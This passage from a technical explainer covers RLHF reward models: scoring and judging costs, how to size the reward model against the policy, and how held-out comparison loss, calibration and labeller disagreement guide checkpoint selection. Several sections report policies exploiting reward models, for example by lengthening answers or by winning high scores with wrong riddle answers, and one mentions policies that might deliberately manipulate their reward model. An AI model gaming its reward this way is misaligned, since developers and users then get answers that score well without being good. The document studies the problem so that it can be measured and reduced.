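Writing the answers takes almost five times as long as the critic's pass over them, although the two need a similar number of operations per token. The policy writes one token at a time and must reread its weights from memory for each one, while a scoring network can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Yan and colleagues found that GPUs ran at less than 40% utilisation while the policy was writing.

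Writing took a much larger share of the time in other measurements than the 31% in this run. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts it above 68%. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) cites an earlier study in which writing took over 85% and updating took about 10%. According to the 2026 paper, the earlier study didn't time scoring separately, but those two figures leave only about 5% for everything else.

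Poor batching or an uncompiled model can still slow scoring. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two small reward models on a laptop GPU. Padding all the answers in a batch to a single fixed length cut the number scored per second to about a quarter of the rate for scoring them one at a time. Grouping answers of similar length raised it to about a third above the one-at-a-time rate. Compiling the model, which PyTorch can do with a single command, cut the median time per answer from 57 to 19 milliseconds. Both changes are easy to try, though the exact gains may not carry over to billion-parameter models on server hardware.

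### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge loses much of this speed advantage. If it reasons in writing before it decides, it has to produce text one token at a time, as the policy does. It also needs memory for a generation cache on top of its weights.

*Think Twice* (2025), which presents a reward model that reasons in two passes, reports that a conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 0.015 seconds to score an answer on two H100 GPUs. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), one call to a language-model judge took 5 to 7 seconds, over 300 times as long. The hardware and tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

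The delay to training was much smaller than that ratio suggests, because much of the judging overlapped with other work. Adding the judge to a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter policy lengthened each step by 23%, from 110.5 to 135.5 seconds, which added about two hours and ten minutes over 312 steps.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap between the judge's own time and the length of the run. Their judges checked each answer against about seven or eight criteria, which multiplies the number of judgements. One judge was a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model with a small trained output layer that gave a probability for each criterion. The other had 8 billion parameters and wrote out a yes-or-no verdict.

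| Judge | Total judging time | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, output layer | 2.33 hours | 8 h 52 min |
| 8B, written verdict | 24.98 hours | 11 h 12 min |

The larger judge's total judging time was 10.7 times as long, but the run took only 26% longer because many judgements ran in parallel. Size probably explains a good part of the difference in judging time, since the 8-billion-parameter model does nearly five times as much computation per token. Its verdicts were short, and a judge that wrote out its reasoning would have taken longer.

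*Think Twice* argues that slow judges need not delay training if the policy keeps updating while they score earlier answers. In this asynchronous setup, the policy learns from answers that an older version of it generated. When Yan and colleagues tested asynchronous training with answers up to five updates old, the reward rose more slowly per step and the final policy was worse.

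## How large should the reward model be relative to the policy?

Developers have not settled on a fixed ratio. They have used reward models from a thirtieth of the policy's size to nine times its size. With the same training data, a larger reward model usually trains a better policy, sometimes even when the reward model is already larger than the policy. The gains are clearest on reasoning tasks and less certain in general conversation. Better comparison data can also make up for a large difference in size.

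### InstructGPT and Llama 2

Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for all their policies, which had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. The reward model was more than four times as large as the smallest policy and about 1/29 the size of the largest.

Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower held-out loss, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the critic. A reward model and critic of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies. Much of this reasoning concerns the critic, so it applies less to developers who train without one.

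Meta instead started the reward model in *Llama 2* (2023) from a checkpoint of the chat model, which ties the reward model's size to that of a chat model. The team wanted the two models to have the same knowledge, because a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. Suppose the policy gives the correct date of an obscure battle in one answer and an invented date in another. A reward model that never learned the date can only score the answers on how they are written, so the one with the invented date may score just as high.

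InstructGPT's results don't show obvious damage of this kind. On tasks where answers should use only the text in the prompt, the trained policies made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is a weak test, because a reward model can check such answers against the prompt and the figure combines policies of all sizes. A better test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although a reward model with more factual knowledge might have led to a larger improvement.

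### Size and held-out accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from the smallest model to the largest therefore raised accuracy by about 11 points, and going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised it by about 3.

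Based on these slopes, doubling the reward model's size gives roughly the same gain as 1.8/1.1 = 1.6 doublings of data, or about 3.1 times as many comparisons. A developer with 20,000 comparisons would need another 42,000 to match that gain, which would cost between $4,200 and $65,000 at $0.10 to $1.55 each. Doubling the size of a 7-billion-parameter reward model adds less than $100 to the cost of its training run, though it also increases memory use and scoring time during reinforcement learning.

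The larger models' advantage carried over to news articles, which were not in the training data. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers on 62.4% of comparisons between news summaries, and one with 6.7 billion agreed on 66.5%, close to the 66.9% agreement among labellers. The larger model also made fewer mistakes when the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary. It scored the wrong version higher 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the smaller model.

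The 6.7-billion-parameter model was still biased toward long answers, though, and a policy could exploit that bias. Labellers had edited some summaries to improve them, and when the improved version was shorter, the model chose it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

Stiennon and colleagues always used the same size for the reward model, policy and critic, so their experiment doesn't show how much a larger reward model helps the policy.

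### Size and the peak gold score

To isolate the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained every reward model on the same 90,000 comparisons. Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and the curves changed smoothly from 3 million parameters to 3 billion, including at the point where the reward model became larger than the policy. Two models with fewer than 3 million parameters scored close to chance, so the team excluded them.

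The PPO formula for the gold score, d(α − β log d) with d² as the KL divergence, helps to explain the improvement. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β e^(α/β − 1).

In an invented example with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1. A larger reward model therefore helps mainly by letting the policy move further before the score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β as greater robustness to answers unlike those in the training data.

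### Reasoning tasks and general conversation

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) used larger models and found a more uneven benefit. The policy had 9 billion parameters, and the two reward models, trained on the same data, had 9 and 32 billion. The table shows benchmark scores before reinforcement learning and after PPO with four answers per prompt.

| Benchmark | Before | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
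|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average by 1.6 points with the smaller reward model and 2.8 with the larger one. When the policy generated 16 answers per prompt instead of four, the average was 53.0 with the smaller model and 53.6 with the larger, so the gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. With GRPO, it shrank from 1.6 points to 0.8. Generating more answers can therefore make up part of the difference when the reward model is smaller. But generating answers is usually the slowest part of a training step, so using a larger reward model is probably a faster way to get the same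 improvement.

The result reversed on AlignBench, which tests how well answers suit users' preferences. Hou and colleagues left out its mathematics and reasoning questions and found a clear advantage for the 9-billion-parameter reward model. They suggest the larger model overfitted to noise in the human preferences.

This exception matters for RLHF because the team trained the reward models on preferences between answers only for general conversation. For mathematics and code, the training data marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Most of the gains in the table are on tasks with a right answer, while the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, the test closest to ordinary RLHF.

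That result comes from only one benchmark and two reward models, though, and noise may not fully explain it. Stiennon and colleagues also used noisy human labels, and their reward models kept getting more accurate up to 13 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used fully consistent labels from a gold reward model, so their results can't show whether larger reward models are more likely to learn labellers' mistakes.

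### Reward models larger than the policy

Some developers now use reward models much larger than the policy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to score answers from policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team also compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the policy learned to exploit the smallest reward model by changing the length of its answers.

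With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the team used no KL penalty and adjusted its scores only to penalise answers that mixed languages. On ArenaHard, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers to difficult user requests, scores rose by 18 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 19 for the larger policy.

The reward model's size didn't stop the 8-billion-parameter policy from losing 21 points on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. The team attributes the loss mainly to an overlap between its training prompts and the test's prompts, and adds that the reward model favoured qualities people like over strict obedience to instructions. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons may simply learn the same preference more accurately.

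Longer output is not always a sign of exploitation. In the RLHF run that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes, output also grew quickly, but mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The judge scored only the final answer, so longer reasoning alone could not have raised the score.

Later models have used even larger judges. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a generative judge with 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active for each token. Such a judge needs memory for all its weights but only does roughly as much computation as a 22-billion-parameter model.

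A moderately sized judge may be enough for some tasks. *DRT* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of different sizes as judges of the steps in a model's reasoning about images and text. Every judge with at least 14 billion parameters led to results within one point of the 235-billion-parameter judge's, but the 8-billion-parameter judge did not. Even after accuracy levelled off, larger judges generally produced policies that reached their answers in fewer tokens.

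### A direct test of both sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of both the judge and the policy on creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This judge then labelled about 22,000 other pairs, which they used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

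The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and the team updated the policy with online DPO. Online DPO needs a judge, unlike ordinary DPO, because the answers are new.

The team compared judges that gave only a verdict with judges that wrote their reasoning first. The table shows the resulting policies' Elo scores, as rated by the gold judge and averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. The approximate figure combines two of the paper's results.

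| Policy | Judge | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | about 1,330 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Among verdict-only judges, more parameters still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter judge with the 14-billion one raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's Elo rating by 163 points, which means the gold judge would prefer the story from the policy trained with the larger judge about 72% of the time. Judges that reasoned first also improved between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but got slightly worse between 8 and 14 billion.

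Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the 16 combinations of policy, judge and verdict format that they tested. With verdict-only judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. With judges that reasoned first, the gains were 119 and 116. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in these runs, but it predicts new runs less well because it has six fitted coefficients and the team trained only one policy for each combination.

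The best way to divide parameters between the two models seems to depend on whether the judge reasons before giving its verdict. With a verdict-only judge and 12 billion parameters in total, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1,645, while a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge reached 1,513. When the judge reasoned first, the smaller policy with the larger judge did better. Total parameter count is a poor measure of cost, though, because the policy runs for every user after training, while the judge is needed only during training. A developer who wants a small deployed model may therefore still prefer the larger judge.

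The main weakness of the study is that all these ratings come from the gold judge. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but nobody checked with human readers whether the policies' stories improved. Stories could also be rated highly despite serious faults. When a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, 94% of the stories at the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. All the models also came from the same family, so the gold judge may have been more likely to favour what the smaller judges rewarded.

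### Larger policies

Larger policies do not always exploit a reward model sooner, which makes it harder to choose the reward model's size. Gao and colleagues expected that they would, and tested this by optimising policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from training. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

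The larger policy gains less because it already writes good answers and so has less to learn from the same reward model. It is more surprising that it overoptimises to a similar degree. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may start with a better model of how people write without being any better at finding the reward model's errors. The larger policy also moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps. They tested only two policy sizes and warn that policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model could behave differently.

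Hou and colleagues found the same decline in benefit with much larger policies. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter policy. The gains also shrank as the policy grew when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model. Scaling up the reward model along with the policy may therefore not preserve the gain.

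In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, larger policies peaked earlier, but only with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. With a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies were still close to their best when training ended, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. With a verdict-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450.

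The decline could be large. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 according to the judge that was training it, but fell from 803 to 501 according to the gold judge. (The two judges' scales can't be compared directly, and the gold ratings here come from a separate set of comparisons from those in the table.)

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who measured how far each policy had moved rather than how many steps it had taken. The larger policies in the newer study might have moved faster and peaked at a similar distance. Raychev and colleagues' KL measurements are too unreliable to settle the question. But developers decide when to check a policy by the number of steps, so a larger policy may need earlier checks even if its KL divergence at the peak is the same.

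### Can better data replace size?

Small reward models can beat much larger ones on benchmarks, as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model did against an earlier 70-billion-parameter model. If the trend Stiennon and colleagues found between size and accuracy continued well beyond the 13 billion parameters they tested, the larger model's size would give it an advantage of about 5.6 points of accuracy. The newer model must have had some other advantage large enough to make up for that.

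Better data is a likely explanation, since the Skywork team found that careful selection improved results. But the two reward models also came from different teams and base models, and newer base models tend to perform better at the same size. The comparison therefore shows that size can matter less than all the other factors combined, but not how much of the difference comes from the data. It also doesn't show that 8 billion parameters are enough, because a larger model might have learned even more from the selected pairs.

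Other experiments help separate the effects of data and model size. For a given number of training examples, Hou and colleagues' reward models improved more when the examples covered more mathematics questions than when they contained more solutions to the same questions. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to best-of-n sampling, regardless of the mix of data and parameters that produced it. If so, developers can reduce the loss by adding data or parameters, whichever is cheaper. With a fixed set of comparisons, this will usually mean trying a larger reward model before buying several times as many labels.

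Benchmarks measure how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers. A small reward model that scores well on them may still be easier to exploit during reinforcement learning than a larger one, so a good score is not enough to justify using the small model with a much larger policy.

### Is judging easier than generating?

One argument for small reward models is that judging is easier than writing. Most people can say which of two stories is better without being able to write either. Gao and colleagues' results give this some support, because a 12-million-parameter reward model improved policies 100 and 500 times its size before overoptimisation set in.

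A simple calculation shows how a weak judge can still be useful. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality X plus random noise Z, where both have an average of zero and follow independent normal distributions. An answer with score s then has an expected true quality of

s × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

If the noise in the scores has the same variance as true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. With a quarter of that noise variance, it would be expected to be 1.6 points better. With a noisier judge, each extra point of reward predicts a smaller improvement, but choosing higher-scoring answers still improves true quality on average.

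Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike the training data. A small reward model may therefore be accurate enough for light optimisation but fail as optimisation continues. Its size matters most for developers who want to train the policy for longer.

The difficulty of judging also depends on the task. A reward model can check a summary against the text in the prompt, but to judge a mathematical solution or an obscure fact it may need much of the knowledge required to produce it. This fits Hou and colleagues' gains from a larger reward model on reasoning tasks. Raychev and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that judging is harder than generating. A larger reward model can help even if judging is easier, because a small one may still make mistakes.

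An example from Gao and colleagues shows the problem. They asked a 1.2-billion-parameter policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter reward model to choose among its answers. From the first 10, it chose "A sponge", which is correct. From 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The 6-billion-parameter gold model correctly scored the sponge higher, at 0.48 compared with −0.34 for the tornado. But when the small model chose from 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

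## What does held-out comparison loss measure, and how is it used to stop training?

Held-out comparison loss measures how much probability a reward model gives to human choices it did not train on. Developers compute it at intervals during training and keep the checkpoint with the lowest value. The loss depends on the model's confidence as well as its ranking, so it can rise while the model ranks as many pairs correctly as before, or more. Disagreement between labellers keeps the loss well above zero. With a thousand held-out pairs, the differences between neighbouring checkpoints are often small enough to be due to chance.

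### The stopping procedure

The formula is the same −log σ(margin) as in training, but the developer only measures the loss and doesn't use it to update the weights. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, set aside some of the comparisons, for example 1,000 out of 100,000.
2. Train on the rest. At regular intervals, save a checkpoint and compute its average loss on the held-out pairs.
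3. Stop when the loss has not improved for several evaluations in a row, or after a fixed number of passes.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss, which may not be the last one.

Waiting for several evaluations prevents one unlucky measurement from ending the run. *Don't stop me now* (2026) cites a study by Prechelt that compared 14 versions of this rule.

Scoring a pair takes a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring 1,000 held-out pairs 20 times adds about 7% to the computation for one pass over 100,000 training comparisons. Labeling those 1,000 pairs costs more than scoring them, between $100 and $1,550 at the prices given earlier.

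Developers use held-out comparisons in different ways. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, fine-tuned reward models on datasets of about 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons, made at least two passes over each, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tracked accuracy rather than loss and trained until it stopped rising, usually after one or two passes. Stiennon and colleagues always made one pass and used held-out comparisons to choose between completed runs. They tried at least seven learning rates, and three to ten random seeds because the order of the data and the scoring layer's initial weights affected the result.

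### Splitting by prompt

If labellers rank several answers to each prompt, the developer has to hold out whole prompts rather than individual comparisons. Suppose a labeller ranks nine answers and the developer holds out only the comparison between the second-ranked and fifth-ranked answers. The training set may still contain comparisons in which the second beat the third and the third beat the fifth. A model that has memorised which answers tend to win can then get the held-out comparison right without having learned anything about new prompts.

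Ranking nine answers without ties gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and all but the eight between neighbouring answers can be inferred from the others. If the comparisons are split at random into training and held-out sets, the held-out loss could therefore keep falling while the model memorises its training data, which is the problem the held-out set is meant to detect.

Ouyang and colleagues went further and split their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and held-out sets. This is a stricter test because one user's prompts often resemble each other. They also removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text.

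A developer can hold out labellers as well. Ouyang and colleagues divided theirs into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. An ordinary split by prompt would not show this gap, because the same people label both sets.

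### Loss and accuracy

Held-out accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, while the loss also depends on the margin between the two scores. Suppose several models each rank seven out of ten held-out pairs correctly. Each model gives all its pairs margins of the same size, positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong.

| Size of the margins | Probability given to the higher-scoring answer | Accuracy | Loss |
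|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 70% | 0.624 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.611 |
| 1 | 73% | 70% | 0.613 |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 0.949 |

The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives to its preferred answer is 70%, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. With margins of 3, the loss is higher than the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer the same score, although the ranking is much better than chance. If the model with margins of 3 ranked eight pairs correctly instead of seven, its loss would be 0.649, still higher than the 0.613 of the model with margins of 1. A developer who chose by loss would then pick the model that ranks fewer pairs correctly.

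Training tends to widen the margins. Once a model ranks a training pair correctly, increasing the margin from 3 to 5 still lowers the loss on that pair, from 0.049 to 0.007. But if the margins on held-out mistakes also grow from 3 to 5, the loss on each mistake rises from 3.05 to 5.01. The held-out loss can therefore rise because the model has become more confident, even if its ranking has not got worse.

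Singhal and colleagues traced many confident mistakes to answer length. They followed the margins on individual training pairs over several passes and found that most stayed close to zero. Where the margins were large, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, and in most of its confident mistakes people had chosen the shorter one. If the same is true of held-out pairs, a rise in the loss could come largely from this bias toward longer answers.

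Ouyang and colleagues found a related mismatch between loss and usefulness when they fine-tuned the starting policy on demonstrations. The policy's held-out loss began to rise after one pass through the data, but further passes kept improving its scores from the reward model and from human raters. They therefore trained for 16 passes and chose the final policy by its reward model score.

### When the scale of the scores matters

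Overconfidence makes no difference to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Tripling every score doesn't change which answer ranks first. Overconfidence also makes little difference to GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any change of scale.

In PPO with a fixed KL penalty, the scale of the reward model's scores affects how far the policy moves from the reference policy. The policy maximises r − β log(π/π_ref), so tripling r has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by three. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. If their reward model's scores had been three times as large, the penalty would have been as weak as β = 0.017 on the original scores.

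Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a fixed penalty, once with the reward model's raw scores and once with scores standardised by a running mean and standard deviation. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, answers averaged 100 tokens before training, 230 after training on raw scores and 128 after training on standardised scores. Language-model judges rated the two trained policies about equally on WebGPT, but on the other two datasets they preferred the policies trained on raw scores, so a policy that changes less during training isn't always better.

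Developers can remove the problem by standardising the scores before reinforcement learning, as Christiano and colleagues did. Calibration still matters if they use the predicted probabilities directly, for example to decide which pairs are close enough to need a human label.

### Recalibration

Overconfidence is easy to correct. The developer freezes the reward model and looks for the single positive number a that gives the lowest held-out loss when the predicted probability is

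σ(a × margin).

For the model with margins of 3 and 70% accuracy, the best value is a = 0.28. This shrinks the margins to 0.85 and lowers the loss from 0.949 to 0.611, without changing the order of any answers.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides the loss in the same way, into calibration error, which the best possible post-processing would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. In the example, these are 0.338 and 0.611. The paper's subtitle, *Refine, Then Calibrate*, suggests a better way to choose a reward model. A developer can rescale each checkpoint, keep the one with the lowest rescaled loss, and use its rescaled scores from then on. The developer would now choose the overconfident model that got eight out of ten pairs right, because its rescaled loss is 0.500.

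*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a similar method called Platt scaling, which converts the score of a single answer into a probability that the answer is good. Platt scaling fits an offset as well as a multiplier. The offset cancels out when two answers are compared, so fitting it requires labels for individual answers. The book adds that a single fit may not be enough, because the same score can mean different things for a programming question and a short story, and because the fit goes out of date as the policy's answers change during reinforcement learning.

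Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of responses are random. During training itself, this assumption keeps the predicted probability of every choice at 5% or above, so no single mistake can add more than about 3.0 to the total loss. In the example with margins of 3, it would reduce the average loss from 0.949 to 0.782.

### The floor set by human disagreement

Even a perfect reward model can't reach a loss of zero on human comparisons, because people disagree. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and every labeller independently picks the better answer with probability q. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

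A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2.

If they agree 73% of the time, q is about 0.84. The best possible model gives the better answer a probability of 0.84 on every pair, and its loss is

−0.84 log 0.84 − 0.16 log 0.16 ≈ 0.44.

The table shows this formula's results for other reported agreement rates. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between labellers and researchers, and the calculation assumes both are equally reliable.

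| Who agreed | Agreement | q | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues: weakest labellers, hardest pairs | 65% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: labellers who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: labellers who did not | 77.3% | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: best labellers, easiest pairs | 85% | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The floor makes a loss curve easier to interpret. A model that gives both responses equal probability has a loss of 0.693. If the floor is 0.44, a held-out loss of 0.55 is more than halfway from there to the floor. A training loss well below the floor means the model has started to memorise individual choices, including labellers' mistakes, while a held-out loss well below it suggests that the training data has leaked into the held-out set.

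The range from 65% to 85% also shows that pairs are not equally hard, which lowers the floor. In the most extreme case, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and labels on the other 54% are coin flips. The agreement rate is still 73%, but the floor is 0.54 × 0.693 = 0.37. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement rate gives a floor between 0.37 and 0.44.

Another measurement by Stiennon and colleagues suggests that the true value is near the top of this range, at least for their data. A single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers did so 77% of the time. The majority should reach about 78% if all pairs were equally hard, but would stay at 72% if every pair were either obvious or a coin flip.

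The highest possible accuracy is uncertain for the same reason. At 73% agreement, it could be anywhere from 73%, in the extreme case, to 84%, if all pairs are equally hard. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% on familiar labellers, which could therefore be close to the maximum or about 11 points below it.

Clearer labels make it easier to compare reward models. Stiennon and colleagues chose between their reward models using only held-out comparisons in which the labeller was fairly confident. They set each labeller's confidence threshold so that choices above it would agree with the researchers 80% of the time. But this leaves out close calls, which a reward model also has to score during reinforcement learning.

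### Sampling error

Accuracy on a held-out set also varies by chance. With 1,000 pairs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145,

or about 1.4 percentage points. Neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less than this. The loss is noisy too, especially for confident models. In the earlier example, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.014 with margins of 1 and 0.043 with margins of 3.

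Two of Singhal and colleagues' results show why the size of the held-out set matters. They added training pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt. Accuracy on WebGPT rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, but with 1,600 held-out pairs the standard error of each figure is about 1.2 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Accuracy on Stack Exchange questions rose from 70% to 72.6%. With 10,000 held-out pairs, the standard error there was about 0.5 points, so this gain is much more convincing.

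A paired test measures the difference between two checkpoints more precisely with the same labels. Both checkpoints score the same pairs, and only the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If there are 60 such pairs out of 1,000, and the newer checkpoint is right on 35 and the older one on 25, the newer checkpoint is 1 percentage point more accurate, with a standard error of √60 / 1,000, or about 0.8 points. Testing the checkpoints on separate sets of 1,000 pairs would give a standard error of about 2 points.

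Even with the paired test, a difference of 1 point is not clear evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. The developer would need about 2,400 held-out pairs for that difference to be twice its standard error, or roughly 17,000 per checkpoint if each were tested on a separate set. To compare losses the same way, the developer subtracts one checkpoint's loss from the other's on each pair, then calculates the standard error of the mean difference.

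These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Twenty-eight rankings of nine answers contain 1,008 pairs but cover only 28 prompts, so the real uncertainty is much larger than the formula gives. It is safer to average the results within each prompt and calculate the standard error across prompts.

### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Choosing the best result from many noisy ones makes it look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard error of 1.4 points. The highest measured accuracy will average almost 73%. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller. If any two of them disagree on 6% of the pairs, as in the paired example, the bias is about 1 point.

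*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces concern about this bias to work from 1998 and 2010. The bias does little harm to the selection of a checkpoint, because checkpoints that are hard to tell apart usually predict held-out choices about equally well. It becomes a problem when developers report the winning score as the model's accuracy, or compare it with the score of a model they tested only once.

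The solution is to keep another held-out set for the final measurement. Stiennon and colleagues used 1,913 posts to choose between models during development and excluded them from their published evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues also had separate validation and test sets.

### Adjusting regularisation instead of stopping

Christiano and colleagues used held-out loss to adjust training, not to decide when to stop. They kept updating the reward model as new labels arrived during the agent's training, so there was no final checkpoint to choose. They trained several reward models, each on comparisons sampled at random with replacement, and averaged their normalised scores. For each model they held out 1/e of the data, or about 37%, which is also the share that this kind of sampling leaves out on average.

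They adjusted the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to keep the ratio of held-out to training loss between 1.1 and 1.5. If the ratio is too high, the model is probably memorising its training data and needs a stronger penalty. A ratio that is too low may mean the penalty is preventing the model from learning. For a training loss of 0.40, the target range corresponds to a held-out loss between 0.44 and 0.60.

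The rule limits the gap between training and held-out loss, but it doesn't ensure that the model predicts well. A training loss of 0.65 and a held-out loss of 0.75 would satisfy it, even though a model that gave every answer the same score would have a lower held-out loss. So a developer who uses the ratio also needs to check the held-out loss itself.

### Held-out comparisons from another source

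Held-out loss can also rise or fall depending on where the test comparisons come from. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They made a single pass over the data and measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

The loss fell steadily with more training data on tests of spotting deliberate flaws in answers. On tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, it fell consistently only for the largest model. On subjective comparisons, which came from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4, it soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one. But accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange pairs kept improving with more data and larger models.

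Wang and colleagues think style is part of the explanation. As training continued, their models relied less on length and formatting, while Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 often favoured longer or more heavily formatted answers. To test this, they fitted a new predictor that combined a rescaled margin with length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. With this correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human comparisons but remained slightly worse on GPT-4's.

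More training data still didn't reduce the subjective loss. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because the correction also rescaled the margins. The floor set by disagreement could explain a flat curve, but not a rising one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the preferences of Stack Exchange voters and the subjective judges also differ in other ways, but they leave the question open.

A single average can hide differences like these even when all the comparisons come from one source. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the held-out Stack Exchange pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where people preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. A developer who tracks the two groups separately can tell whether a reward model is still learning to recognise good short answers.

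## How many passes over the comparisons should a reward model make?

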